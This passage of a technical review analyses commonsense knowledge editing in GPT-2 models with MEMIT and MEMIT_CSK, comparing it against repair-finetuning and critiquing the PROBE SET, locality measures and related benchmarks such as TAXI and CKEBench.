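$$W_1 = \arg\min_{W}\left(\sum_{\text{old}}\lVert Wk-m\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{new}}\lVert Wk-m\rVert^2\right)$$

This has an exact solution. Put the old keys and values into the columns of two matrices, *K*₀ and *M*₀, and the new ones into *K*₁ and *M*₁. Write the new weights as *W*₀ + Δ. At the minimum,

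$$(W_0+\Delta)(K_0K_0^{\top}+K_1K_1^{\top}) = M_0K_0^{\top}+M_1K_1^{\top}$$

MEMIT assumes that pretraining already left *W*₀ at the best fit for the old pairs, which means that *W*₀*K*₀*K*₀ᵀ = *M*₀*K*₀ᵀ. Subtracting that equation and solving for Δ gives the update:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1-W_0K_1, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^{\top}$$

*R* is the difference between the outputs the edit requires and the outputs the old weights produce. *C*₀ summarizes the directions that the keys stored in pretraining tend to take. The formula needs only this summary, not a list of the keys, which nobody has. MEMIT estimates it from the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, then multiplies the estimate by a constant λ that sets how strongly to protect old associations. For GPT-J, λ was 15,000.

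For a single edit, the formula implies that the layer makes a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of the correction, where *s* = *k*ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k* is large when the key is unlike those of ordinary text. If *s* is 3, the layer makes 75% of the correction. Doubling λ halves *s* to 1.5, and the layer makes only 60%. Meng and colleagues found that raising λ protected unrelated facts but made fewer edits succeed, and that the best balance was at a λ of around 10,000.

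Finally, MEMIT spreads the work over the chosen layers, because smaller changes to each are less likely to do damage. If *L* is the last of them, layer *l* has to supply

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z-h}{L-l+1}$$

MEMIT therefore updates layer 6's weights with the aim of closing a third of the gap between *h* and *z*. It then runs the model again to measure the remaining gap, and aims to close half of that at layer 7 and whatever is left at layer 8. If the update to layer 6 closes less than a third of the gap, the updates to the later layers partly make up the difference.

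The edit has worked if the model with the new weights, given "Soil absorbs oil:" and with no hidden states replaced, assigns a higher probability to "True" than to "False". Correcting "Tree kicks ball", which both models wrongly labeled True, differs only in the target word, "False". *K*₁ has one column for each edit, so one calculation per layer can handle hundreds of corrections.

### What MEMIT_CSK changes

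Ordinary MEMIT edits the last token of the subject. A plausibility judgment depends on the verb and object too, so Gupta and colleagues also allowed edits at the last token of the verb or the object. They called the modified method MEMIT_CSK, for "common sense knowledge".

Their other change is to the search for layers. In their account, MEMIT takes the layer with the highest average indirect effect (AIE) in severed tracing and edits it together with the four layers below. This ignores whatever lies above the peak. They illustrate the problem with a made-up model of ten layers:

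| Layer | AIE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0 |

The peak is at layer 5, so MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, whose average is (0.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.22. Layers 4 to 8 have the highest average of any five consecutive layers, (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3)/5 = 0.38. MEMIT_CSK tries both windows and keeps whichever corrects the model better on the Edit Validation Set. It also tries windows of three layers and windows shifted by one layer. For the object, it also tries the lowest layers, where tracing had shown a small extra peak.

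Comparing the two methods' best settings shows which change helped. The scores are F1 on the Edit Validation Set. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and on balanced data like this it is almost the same as accuracy.

| | Original MEMIT (subject) | Subject, wider layer search | Best word, wider layer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, GPT-2 Large | 88.53 | 88.53 | 93.78 (verb) |
| PEP3k, GPT-2 XL | 90.51 | 90.51 | 95.09 (verb) |
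| 20Q, GPT-2 Large | 85.31 | 85.33 | 87.09 (object) |
| 20Q, GPT-2 XL | 90.32 | 92.31 | 92.31 (subject) |

On PEP3k, the wider search chose the same layers that MEMIT would have used for the subject, and the whole gain came from moving the edit from the subject to the verb. The choice of layers made a real difference only for GPT-2 XL on 20Q. MEMIT_CSK also tries MEMIT's own setting, so it could hardly have done worse than MEMIT on the data used for choosing, which makes the separate Edit Set the better test.

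### Results against repair-finetuning

Repair-finetuning, the baseline, continues training the base-finetuned model on the statements it got wrong. Gupta and colleagues ran one version with the settings that worked best on the Edit Validation Set, including the number of passes through the data. The other version used early stopping: it ran for up to ten passes and kept the model with the highest F1 on the Edit Set itself. This gave it an advantage over the edits, whose layers and learning rates were chosen on the Edit Validation Set.

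Efficacy is the share of wrong answers that an update corrects, and relapse is the share of right answers that it breaks. For GPT-2 XL on the two Edit Sets, the results were:

| | PEP3k F1 | Efficacy | Relapse | 20Q F1 | Efficacy | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-finetuned | 76.47 | – | – | 75.77 | – | – |
| Repair, early stopping | 80.93 | 50.83% | 9.82% | 77.36 | 30.97% | 7.80% |
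| Repair, fixed passes | 56.89 | 98.89% | 55.25% | 48.02 | 88.63% | 64.96% |
| Subject edit | 84.72 | 77.22% | 12.98% | 86.46 | 65.73% | 6.90% |
| Verb edit | 91.90 | 88.33% | 7.00% | 79.03 | 35.91% | 7.11% |
| Object edit | 86.69 | 72.78% | 8.97% | 88.09 | 76.60% | 8.21% |

The best edit outscored the best repair-finetuning by 10.97 points on PEP3k and 10.73 on 20Q. Every other edit also outscored it, including the PEP3k subject edit, which has the same layers and validation scores as the original MEMIT.

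The 91.90 for the verb edit follows from its efficacy and relapse. PEP3k's Edit Set has 1,531 statements, and the published percentages fit a base-finetuned model that got 1,171 of them right and 360 wrong. Correcting 88.33% of the mistakes gains 318 statements, and breaking 7.00% of the right answers loses 82:

$$\frac{1{,}171 - 82 + 318}{1{,}531} = \frac{1{,}407}{1{,}531} = 91.90\%$$

The edit fixed nearly four statements for each one it broke. Even a small relapse percentage can mean many broken answers, because the model started with over three times as many right answers as wrong ones. The fixed-pass version of repair-finetuning corrected 356 of the 360 mistakes but broke 647 right answers, leaving the model less accurate than before.

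Another reason efficacy means little without relapse is that choosing answers at random would correct half of a model's mistakes, more than the verb edit corrected on 20Q. It would also make half of the model's right answers wrong.

In GPT-2 Large, the best edit also beat the best repair-finetuning on both Edit Sets, by 8.16 points each time, a smaller lead than in GPT-2 XL. The verb edit scored 89.08 on PEP3k, against 80.92 for the best repair-finetuning, and the object edit scored 84.61 on 20Q, against 76.45. The subject edit (79.36) and the object edit (77.65) scored below repair-finetuning on PEP3k. The study's abstract reports leads of 10.97 and 10.73 points for both models, but those figures apply only to XL.

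### Was repair-finetuning a fair baseline?

On the Edit Validation Set, where the researchers could tune both methods, repair-finetuning did far better. In GPT-2 Large it even beat the best edit:

| Edit Validation Set, F1 | Repair-finetuning | Best edit |
|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, GPT-2 Large | 95.75 | 93.78 |
| PEP3k, GPT-2 XL | 90.16 | 95.09 |
| 20Q, GPT-2 Large | 91.32 | 87.09 |
| 20Q, GPT-2 XL | 85.71 | 92.31 |

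Much of editing's advantage therefore comes from how well its settings carry over to new data, which Gupta and colleagues call configuration generalization. This is useful because it avoids a new search for settings with every batch of corrections. But the way they carried over the settings for repair-finetuning probably made that method look worse than it is.

The best setting for GPT-2 XL on PEP3k was ten passes with eight statements per weight update. This makes about 90 updates on the 70 mistakes in the Edit Validation Set, but 450 on the 360 mistakes in the Edit Set. Five times as many updates at the same learning rate could easily explain why the model broke so many right answers. Early stopping limits the number of updates, but after 90 of them the model would have been trained on each mistake only twice instead of ten times. Using 40 statements per update would have kept both the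 ten passes and the 90 updates, though the learning rate might then have needed tuning again, since repair-finetuning was very sensitive to small changes in it.

MEMIT has less trouble of this kind because it searches for each statement's target state separately. But more edits give the new pairs more weight relative to the old ones, which may partly explain why relapse for the verb edit rose from 4.24% on the Edit Validation Set to 7.00% on the Edit Set.

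Training only on mistakes also handicaps repair-finetuning. In a task with two answers, a model can fit such data perfectly by reversing all its previous answers, and the data don't penalise it for reversing the correct ones. *C*₀ gives MEMIT some protection, although *C*₀ represents ordinary text and not plausibility statements in particular. Mixing correctly classified statements into the training data would give repair-finetuning similar protection, but Gupta and colleagues don't mention doing this.

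They also don't mention limiting which weights repair-finetuning could change. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that, for encyclopedic facts, training all the weights performed poorly and damaged the model's general abilities, while training a single well-chosen part of one layer avoided both problems. They also found that many editing studies had trained on one fact until the model learned it and then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through all the facts repeatedly, as in normal training, raised the success rate of one fine-tuning method on LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Repair-finetuning already works in passes, so it avoids that mistake.

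With 3,000 question-answering facts in LLaMA-3-8B, their localized version had a success rate of 99.0%, compared with 26.2% for MEMIT. That comparison puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because the edits were meant to accumulate over time. In the original MEMIT study, MEMIT edited 10,000 facts from the same dataset into GPT-J in a single batch, with a success rate of 96.7% on a more lenient test. Still, a version of repair-finetuning that trained one early MLP matrix on a mixture of right and wrong statements might close much of the ten-point gap. Until someone tries it, the PEP3k and 20Q results show only that MEMIT_CSK beats one rather weak form of fine-tuning.

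Editing is also sensitive to when the search for *z* stops. An optional setting ends the search once the target answer reaches a chosen probability. In tests on GPT-2 Large with PEP3k's Edit Validation Set, stopping at 0.70 corrected only 54% of the mistakes, while stopping at 0.90 corrected 91%, the same as not stopping early. This would make sense if the weight update only partly reproduces *z*, because a target that barely favours "True" leaves no margin for the shortfall. Another setting penalises side effects on the model's other predictions during the search. Varying its strength from 0.001 to 1 changed accuracy little, keeping it between 90.8% and 92.8%. The main results used the default for both settings, so neither was tuned to produce them.

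### Which word is the best one to edit?

The best word depends on the dataset. On PEP3k, the verb gave the best results in both models and on both sets of statements. In GPT-2 XL, it led the object by only 291 correct statements to 289 on the Edit Validation Set, but by about 80 on the Edit Set.

On 20Q, the verb was clearly the worst word to edit, but the best word depended on the dataset split. For GPT-2 XL, the subject edit scored higher on the Edit Validation Set (92.31 against 91.12 for the object, a difference of six statements), while the object edit scored higher on the Edit Set (88.09 against 86.46). Choosing the word in advance from the validation scores, as the study's design intends, would have meant picking the subject, and the lead over repair-finetuning would have been 9.10 points instead of 10.73. The study's text also disagrees with its results table about which edit produced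 the largest gain on the Edit Validation Set, 17.58 points. The text lists the object edit, and the table lists the subject edit.

One reason to expect differences between the words is that their keys contain different information. Every statement that begins with "Soil" has the same key at that word, because the rest of the statement comes later. The key at "absorbs" is specific to "Soil absorbs", and only the key at "oil" can reflect the whole statement.

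Shared keys are a known weakness of MEMIT. Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, gave it batches of facts about one person, John Smith. The layer then had to return a different value for each fact from the same key, which no matrix can do. With 100 such facts in GPT-J, only 27% of the edits worked, compared with 100% when every fact had a different subject. Success also fell when the keys were merely similar. Dong and colleagues raised the 27% success rate to 51% by finding one compromise value for all the facts that share a subject.

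Plausibility edits have only two possible answers, so two corrections with the same key clash mainly when they go in opposite directions. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "A man swallows a paintball" and wrongly accepts "A man swallows a desk". A subject edit has to push the state at "man" towards True for the first sentence and towards False for the second. A verb edit has the same problem because "A man swallows" is identical in both, so only an object edit can separate them.

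Sharing can also break right answers, since pushing "man" towards True affects every other statement about a man. This fits the PEP3k results for GPT-2 XL, where the subject edit had the highest relapse of the three edits, but not the 20Q results, where it had the lowest. By the same reasoning, the object edit should do best, but it had the lowest efficacy on PEP3k. This may be partly due to the layers edited. The best object edits in GPT-2 XL were in layers 3 to 5 for PEP3k and 1 to 3 for 20Q, where attention has had little chance to bring in the other words. The key at "oil" may then be nearly the same in every statement that ends with "oil".

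Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a single best word exists. An easy first step towards an answer would be to count how many edits in each dataset share a subject, verb phrase or object, and how many of those go in opposite directions.

### What a corrected answer means

To edit "Soil absorbs oil", someone must first know that the model gets it wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, that also determines the correct one. A list of the 360 misclassified statements, with a rule that reverses the model's answer to each, would have an efficacy of 100% and a relapse of zero, but it would contain no common sense beyond what the labels supplied.

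MEMIT_CSK differs from such a list because it changes weights that the model uses for every statement. Relapse is therefore the more informative of the two measures, since it covers statements that the edits did not target. However, it can only reveal harm, because the experiment edited every mistake in the Edit Set and left none untouched that could have improved. The rise from 76.47 to 91.90 therefore differs in kind from the gain from base-finetuning, which was measured on statements whose labels the model had never seen.

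Even when an edit corrects a statement, the model may be using a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand* (2025) tested encyclopedic edits made with MEMIT's family of methods by negating the questions. An edit that makes "English" the answer to a question should not also make it the answer to the negated question, but the edited models gave the new answer almost as often in both cases. The equivalent check here would be "Soil does not absorb oil", which the model should judge False after the edit. A model that had only learned to say "True" after "Soil" and a form of "absorb" would get this wrong, and neither efficacy nor relapse would reveal the error.

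An edit is less likely to succeed by simply reversing a verdict when a question has more than two possible answers. *CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) used multiple-choice questions with five options about unusual uses and places for household objects, such as a butter knife that someone keeps for tightening screws. After 50 edits in a row, GPT-2 XL with MEMIT_CSK scored 0.87 on the edited questions. LLaMA 3.2 3B scored 0.90 with ordinary MEMIT and 0.93 with AlphaEdit, a later method designed to limit side effects. Because the models differ, these scores can't rank the methods. The GPT-2 XL result does suggest that MEMIT_CSK can install answers other than True and False, although here too the editor supplied the answer.

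The existing data would be enough to test directly whether the edits improve the model's judgment. An experimenter could edit the mistakes in one half of the Edit Set and then measure accuracy on the other half, where GPT-2 XL starts at about 76%. If accuracy rose, the edits would have improved the model's judgment of statements that had not been edited. If it fell, they would have corrected individual statements while making the model worse at judging others. Gupta and colleagues did not run this test, though they did check statements closely related to the edited ones.

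## Does a corrected judgment carry over to related statements?

A corrected judgment carries over fairly well to related statements that keep the edited word, but poorly to statements that replace it with a synonym. Correcting a judgment also changes many others that should have stayed the same. For Gupta and colleagues' best PEP3k edit, the average score on related statements is about what randomly changing answers would produce, although they describe the edited models' results as balanced.

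### What the PROBE SET tests

Gupta and colleagues started with the Edit Set statements that base-finetuned GPT-2 Large and XL both got wrong, 265 from PEP3k and 381 from 20Q. For each one, they had GPT-3 write up to five variations of each kind, plus two short reasons. After removing badly formatted output and checking some examples by hand, they had 8,373 variations for PEP3k and 11,989 for 20Q. They call the whole collection the PROBE SET. The edits target only the original statements, and the variations serve as tests.

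One of the originals is "Furnishings make noise", which 20Q labels False. Both models accepted it, so an edit has to change the answer to False:

| Test | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected neighbourhood, new subject | Computers make noise | same as before |
| Unaffected neighbourhood, new object | Furnishings make color | same as before |
| Affected neighbourhood, subject synonym | Fixtures make noise | False |
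| Affected neighbourhood, verb synonym | Furnishings produce noise | False |
| Affected neighbourhood, object synonym | Furnishings make sound | False |
| Affected paraphrase | Furniture can be a source of noise | False |
| Affected reasoning, first step | Furnishings are inanimate objects | True |
| Affected reasoning, second step | Inanimate objects cannot make noise | True |

The unaffected tests measure stability, not accuracy. If GPT-2 XL wrongly rejected "Computers make noise" before the edit, it must still reject it afterward to pass. The unedited model scores 100% on these tests by definition. On the affected tests, it averages only 27% for PEP3k and 32% for 20Q, mostly because it repeats its mistakes on similar statements.

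Even a perfect edit would lose points on some of these items. GPT-3 was instructed to use a "completely unrelated" word in the unaffected neighbourhoods, but its replacements for "noise" included "music" and "laughter". A model that has learned that furnishings make no noise should also reject "Furnishings make music". If the model accepted that statement before the edit, the test counts this improvement as damage. The second reason is also false, since computers are inanimate and make noise.

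Another weakness of the reasoning test is that its two sentences are premises that support the corrected judgment, not consequences of it. A model could therefore judge "Furnishings make noise" to be false without changing its judgments about inanimate objects in general. And because the right answer is always True, a model can raise its score just by answering "True" more often.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

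These are the percentages for PEP3k, rounded to one decimal place:

| Update | Targets fixed | Unaffected: new subject | Unaffected: new object | Subject synonym | Verb synonym | Object synonym | Paraphrase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 21.0 | 23.5 | 23.3 | 33.6 | 31.1 |
| Repair, early stopping | 39.6 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 33.9 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
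| Repair, fixed passes | 99.6 | 24.0 | 27.8 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 87.2 | 68.7 | 62.3 |
| Subject edit | 72.1 | 81.2 | 64.2 | 27.8 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 47.9 | 35.9 |
| Verb edit | 87.9 | 59.2 | 57.1 | 57.4 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 37.4 | 31.1 |
| Object edit | 75.5 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 27.9 | 44.0 | 34.7 |

And for 20Q:

| Update | Targets fixed | Unaffected: new subject | Unaffected: new object | Subject synonym | Verb synonym | Object synonym | Paraphrase | Reasoning |
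|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 29.4 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| Repair, early stopping | 21.5 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 38.3 | 35.4 |
| Repair, fixed passes | 79.3 | 38.9 | 37.9 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 60.2 | 40.7 |
| Subject edit | 61.9 | 87.2 | 71.0 | 34.5 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 51.8 | 37.9 |
| Verb edit | 35.7 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 37.4 | 29.8 | 47.3 | 35.9 | 37.8 |
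| Object edit | 72.2 | 76.2 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 33.8 | 47.9 | 41.9 |

The verb edit, which gave the best overall accuracy on PEP3k, corrects 87.92% of the judgments it targets, but it changes about two in five of the judgments that should stay the same. The score on paraphrases rises by less than four points, to 37.41%, and the score on reasoning stays at 31.13%, the same as before the edit.

On PEP3k, the subject edit averages 45.40% across the five affected tests, nearly as high as the verb edit's 46.28%, and it preserves far more of the unaffected judgments (72.68% against 58.15%). Part of that advantage comes from the test design, because the PROBE SET has no unaffected neighbourhood with a new verb. Every statement that should stay the same therefore still contains the verb that the verb edit targeted, while for subject and object edits, half of the unaffected statements no longer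 contain the edited word.

None of the edits improves the reasoning score by more than five points, whereas early-stopped repair-finetuning raises it from 31.13% to 55.66% on PEP3k but lowers it slightly on 20Q. A shift towards answering "True" might explain the PEP3k gain, and the published scores aren't enough to rule that out.

### A memory keyed to particular words

All six edits in GPT-2 XL and all six in GPT-2 Large score lower on synonyms of the edited word than on the other two synonym tests. For example, suppose the 20Q object edit corrects "Furnishings make noise" at the word "noise". Scores rise from 33.02% to 61.90% on statements like "Fixtures make noise" and from 24.78% to 60.37% on those like "Furnishings produce noise", but only from 29.38% to 33.76% on those like "Furnishings make sound".

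The same list of subject synonyms gives good results after an object edit and poor results after a subject edit, so the outcome depends on whether the edited word is still in the statement. Rare or badly chosen synonyms can't explain this difference, though GPT-3's substitutes for "furnishings" do include "appurtenances" and "accoutrements", which GPT-2 may handle poorly.

The mathematics of MEMIT predicts this behaviour. The update changes a layer's output for the edited word's key, *k*, and another word has its own key, *k*′. If the layer contained only this one edit, the share of the correction that reaches the other word would be

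$$\frac{\Delta k'}{\Delta k} = \frac{k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k}$$

A ratio can describe the two changes because they have the same direction. *C*₀ summarises the keys of ordinary text, so the formula compares the two keys after discounting what most words have in common. In an invented example, "True" leads "False" by 1.0 in logits before the edit, and the full correction shifts this difference by 3.0 towards "False". If "sound" receives 30% of the correction, the shift is 0.9, and the model still answers "True".

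In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of similarity for encyclopedic facts in LLaMA-2-7B. When they rephrased a subject, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", the similarity of its key to the original generally fell from 1.0 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. MEMIT's success rate fell from 99.3% to 73.3% on rephrased subjects. They also found that unrelated text can have a key close to the edited one. For example, the key for "Michael Jordan" resembled the key at "Kobe" in a passage about another basketball player.

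Spillover is hard to avoid between plausibility statements that share a word. A subject edit applies the same change at "Furnishings" in "Furnishings make color" and "Furnishings make sound", because the key there is the same, so the model has to distinguish the two statements later. After the subject edit on 20Q, 87.22% of the judgments that should be unaffected stay the same when the subject is new, but only 71.00% do when the object is new and the subject is kept. The object edit reverses this, preserving 76.24% with a new subject and 92.26% with a new object. The object edit does not show this pattern on PEP3k, where both figures are close to 58%.

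*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect for factual edits. An edit affects prompts about unrelated facts more when their wording resembles the edit.

### Is the generalization better than random changes?

Gupta and colleagues argue that editing gives balanced improvements, while repair-finetuning has to trade performance on affected statements against performance on unaffected ones. A fair test of this claim needs a baseline, because an update that changes answers at random would also correct some of the affected statements. The study doesn't include one, but its published scores allow a rough calculation.

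Let *p* be the share of unaffected judgments that changed, and *b* the unedited model's average score on the affected tests. Suppose the update flips every kind of related answer at the same rate *p*, whether the answer was right or wrong. Right answers stay right if they don't flip, and wrong ones become right if they do, so

$$\text{unaffected} = 1-p, \qquad \text{affected} = b(1-p) + (1-b)p$$

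For the PEP3k verb edit, *b* is 26.51% and *p* is 41.85%, which gives 0.2651 × 0.5815 + 0.7349 × 0.4185, or about 46.2%. The observed average is 46.28%. The same calculation for every update in GPT-2 XL gives:

| Update | PEP3k, random flips | PEP3k, observed | 20Q, random flips | 20Q, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, early stopping | 37.3% | 41.2% | 36.7% | 36.3% |
| Repair, fixed passes | 61.3% | 77.8% | 54.2% | 59.4% |
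| Subject edit | 39.3% | 45.4% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Verb edit | 46.2% | 46.3% | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| Object edit | 46.3% | 43.7% | 37.7% | 49.2% |

The 20Q object edit (*b* = 32.05%, *p* = 15.75%) beats its reference by more than 11 points, so its changes fall on wrong answers more often than random flips would. The PEP3k verb edit has no such advantage on average. On PEP3k, fixed-pass repair-finetuning beats its reference by more than any edit does, although it leaves only a quarter of the unaffected judgments unchanged. The claim that editing in general achieves balanced generalization is therefore too strong.

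The PEP3k verb edit closely matches its reference overall because two differences cancel out. The edit does much better than the reference on subject and object synonyms, which keep the edited verb, and worse on verb synonyms, paraphrases and reasons. The close match therefore doesn't mean that the edit flips answers at random.

A tougher reference allows for the direction of the edit. Suppose that correcting "Furnishings make noise" pushes every statement containing the edited word towards "False", whatever the statement means. Some related answers switch to "False", and none switch away from it. If the unrelated statements started with the same share of "False" answers as the synonyms did, the synonyms' score should rise by exactly the share of unrelated judgments that changed. Using only the tests that keep the edited word gives:

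| Edit | Synonyms, unedited | Unrelated judgments changed | Synonyms, expected from a one-way push | Synonyms, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k, verb | 22.2% | 41.9% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| 20Q, object | 28.9% | 23.8% | 52.7% | 61.1% |

On this assumption, the PEP3k verb edit that corrects "Soil absorbs oil" has much the same effect on "Dirt absorbs oil" as on "Rocks absorb oil". The 20Q object edit still seems to favour statements with a related meaning, but this depends on how many of the unrelated statements already had the target answer before the edit. If half of them did, an edit that only pushed answers towards the target would give a score of about 62.7%, slightly more than the observed score. Publishing the model's answers before editing for the unaffected neighbourhoods would settle the question.

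### How should one measure what an edit leaves alone?

In the PROBE SET's unaffected tests, Gupta and colleagues compare the edited model's answers with those it gave before the edit. This avoids a fault in the usual tests of edit locality, meaning how far an edit leaves other behaviour unchanged. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) later pointed out that most tests compare the edited model with a fixed list of correct answers, which the model may never have given. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the listed answer only 33% of the time before any edit.

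The usual tests can also miss large changes. One of them checks only whether the model still prefers the old answer to the edit's new one. After 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL with MEMIT's usual protection of old associations, this score fell modestly, from 77.8% to 73.3%. Yet the model's most probable next token had changed for 36.5% of the prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit, by how much their top-ranked tokens overlap or by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

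$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y P_{\text{before}}(y)\log\frac{P_{\text{before}}(y)}{P_{\text{after}}(y)}$$

The PROBE SET records only which of two labels the model prefers, so it would benefit from a measure such as KL divergence. In one hypothetical case, an edit lowers the probability of "True" for "Computers make noise" from 0.95 to 0.55. The answer stays the same, so the test records no damage, although the KL divergence is 0.41. In another hypothetical case, the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, and the test records a changed judgment although the divergence is only 0.0008. Some of the changed judgments on PEP3k may be small shifts in probability, and some of the preserved ones may involve large shifts.

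Liu and colleagues show that their measures closely track the strength of MEMIT's protection, while the older scores hardly change. This is useful evidence that the measures are sensitive, but they measure total change, so they don't distinguish bad changes from good ones. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) has the same limitation. It avoids the need for listed answers by making small changes to a fact's embeddings and comparing the model's hidden states before and after the edit. Either method would count a new, correct rejection of "Furnishings make music" as a loss of stability.

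It also helps to know which way the answers moved. *KLOD* (2026) separates locality damage into answers that switch to the edit's target and all other changes. On ZsRE, one version of its editing method lost 49 points of locality, with switches to the target accounting for less than 0.1 of a point. On CounterFact, they accounted for 19 of the 98 points lost. So when many answers are possible, most of the damage can come from changes other than the new answer leaking into other questions. Leakage is much harder to avoid when the only answers are True and False. Reporting the direction of each change would provide the figure missing from the one-way calculation above.

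Some benchmarks don't reward an editor for withholding a correction. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) studied editors that store corrections outside the model and decide for each question whether to use them. Across 1,689 questions from three datasets, ignoring the stored corrections was never the only choice that succeeded. The PROBE SET is better in this respect because an editor that applies its correction everywhere loses points on "Computers make noise".

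### Does a new category bring new properties?

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests the consequences of an edit, whereas the reasons in the PROBE SET test premises. It changes the category of a familiar thing and checks whether the thing's properties change accordingly. If a Siamese becomes a kind of dog, it should bark instead of meowing but still have four legs. The benchmark contains 976 such edits to animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments, and 9,168 multiple-choice questions about properties. The editing methods receive only the new category.

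Powell and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B with fine-tuning, with ROME, and with in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone and puts "Imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog" into the prompt. They also gave similar questions to 19 people, who answered 100 each:

| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category accepted | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
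| Properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

Guessing would score roughly 25%. The unedited model scores lower than that on the properties that should change, because the old property, such as meowing, is among the options. Fine-tuning teaches the model the new category almost perfectly but does no better than guessing on the properties that follow from it. ROME does better, but only half as well as people.

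The questions keep the edited subject ("A sound a Siamese makes is" still contains "Siamese"), so word-specific keys can't be the main reason for ROME's low score. In-context editing, which states the new category, scores only four points higher, so much of the difficulty probably lies in working out the consequences. A larger model might do better with both methods.

Old categories may also interfere with learning new ones. *Latent Taxonomies* trained models on one set of made-up categories and then regrouped the same entities into another. These models were worse at extending properties within the new categories than models that had never learned the old ones. The experiment used ordinary training, so the interference isn't unique to weight editing.

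The key does matter when a question reverses the order. Given "One type of dog is a", the model has to produce "Siamese" before it has processed the word whose key the edit changed. ROME's score on properties that should change falls from 43% to 10% on reversed questions. In-context editing scores 100%, but Powell and colleagues suspect this is only because the prompt already contains the right word.

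An edit can also fail when the model has to answer in a different form. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand* reports that after MEMIT edited facts from CounterFact into Qwen2.5-7B, the model gave the new answer 93.4% of the time when completing a sentence. When asked whether the completed sentence was true or false, it was right only 37.3% of the time. Plausibility edits target the true-or-false judgment instead of the completion, so they could fail in the opposite direction. A model that now labels "Furnishings make noise" False might still describe noisy furniture when writing freely, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

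## Are free-text events and general rules localized in the same way?

Causal tracing points to early MLP layers for short plausibility statements, but its results for everyday events and general rules are more spread out. For events, the spread may come largely from how the researchers traced them. For rules, the effect peaks at two depths, and editing the model at both helps it apply a changed rule to new numbers.

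### A benchmark of everyday events

In *Commonsense Knowledge Editing Based on Free-Text in LLMs*, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to trace and edit commonsense knowledge written in whole sentences. Their data came from ATOMIC, an Allen Institute database that links pairs of events or descriptions by named relations. They rewrote each relation as a phrase, so that "xWant" became "as a result, PersonX wants". For example, the prompt "PersonX about to get married, as a result, PersonX wants to" has the target answer "live happily ever after".

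The resulting benchmark, CKEBench, has 15,600 items and 23 relations covering physical things, social interaction and sequences of events. Two of the relations, HasProperty (what a thing is like) and CapableOf (what it can do), are close to the subject matter of PEP3k and 20Q, but they account for only 940 of the roughly 96,000 ATOMIC entries that the researchers started from. The largest relation in the finished benchmark, with 3,224 items, concerns what an event implies about the person involved. CKEBench therefore mostly tests knowledge of motives, reactions and consequences, and has little on physical plausibility, such as whether a man can swallow a paintball.

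It also brings back the problem that True-or-False labels had avoided, because a sensible answer gets a low score if it differs from the one target CKEBench lists. Someone about to marry, for example, may want to book a honeymoon or calm their nerves.

### Tracing an answer of several words

Huang and colleagues adapted causal tracing in two ways. They added noise to the whole event, meaning everything before the relation phrase, and they replaced the answer's probability with a similarity rating. After restoring a state, they let the model write its answer. GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 8B each rated how close this text was to the target, and the layer's score was the average of the two ratings.

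Their reason was that an answer of several words has no directly available probability. In fact a language model does assign one, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words:

$$P(o_1,\dots,o_n\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(o_j\mid x,o_1,\dots,o_{j-1})$$

Suppose the four words of "live happily ever after" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives the whole answer a probability of 0.072. If restoring a state raises the first word's probability to 0.3, the total rises to 0.108, and an ordinary trace would record the gain. The similarity score might not change, because "have", at 0.4, might still be the most likely first word, and the model would then write the same text as before.

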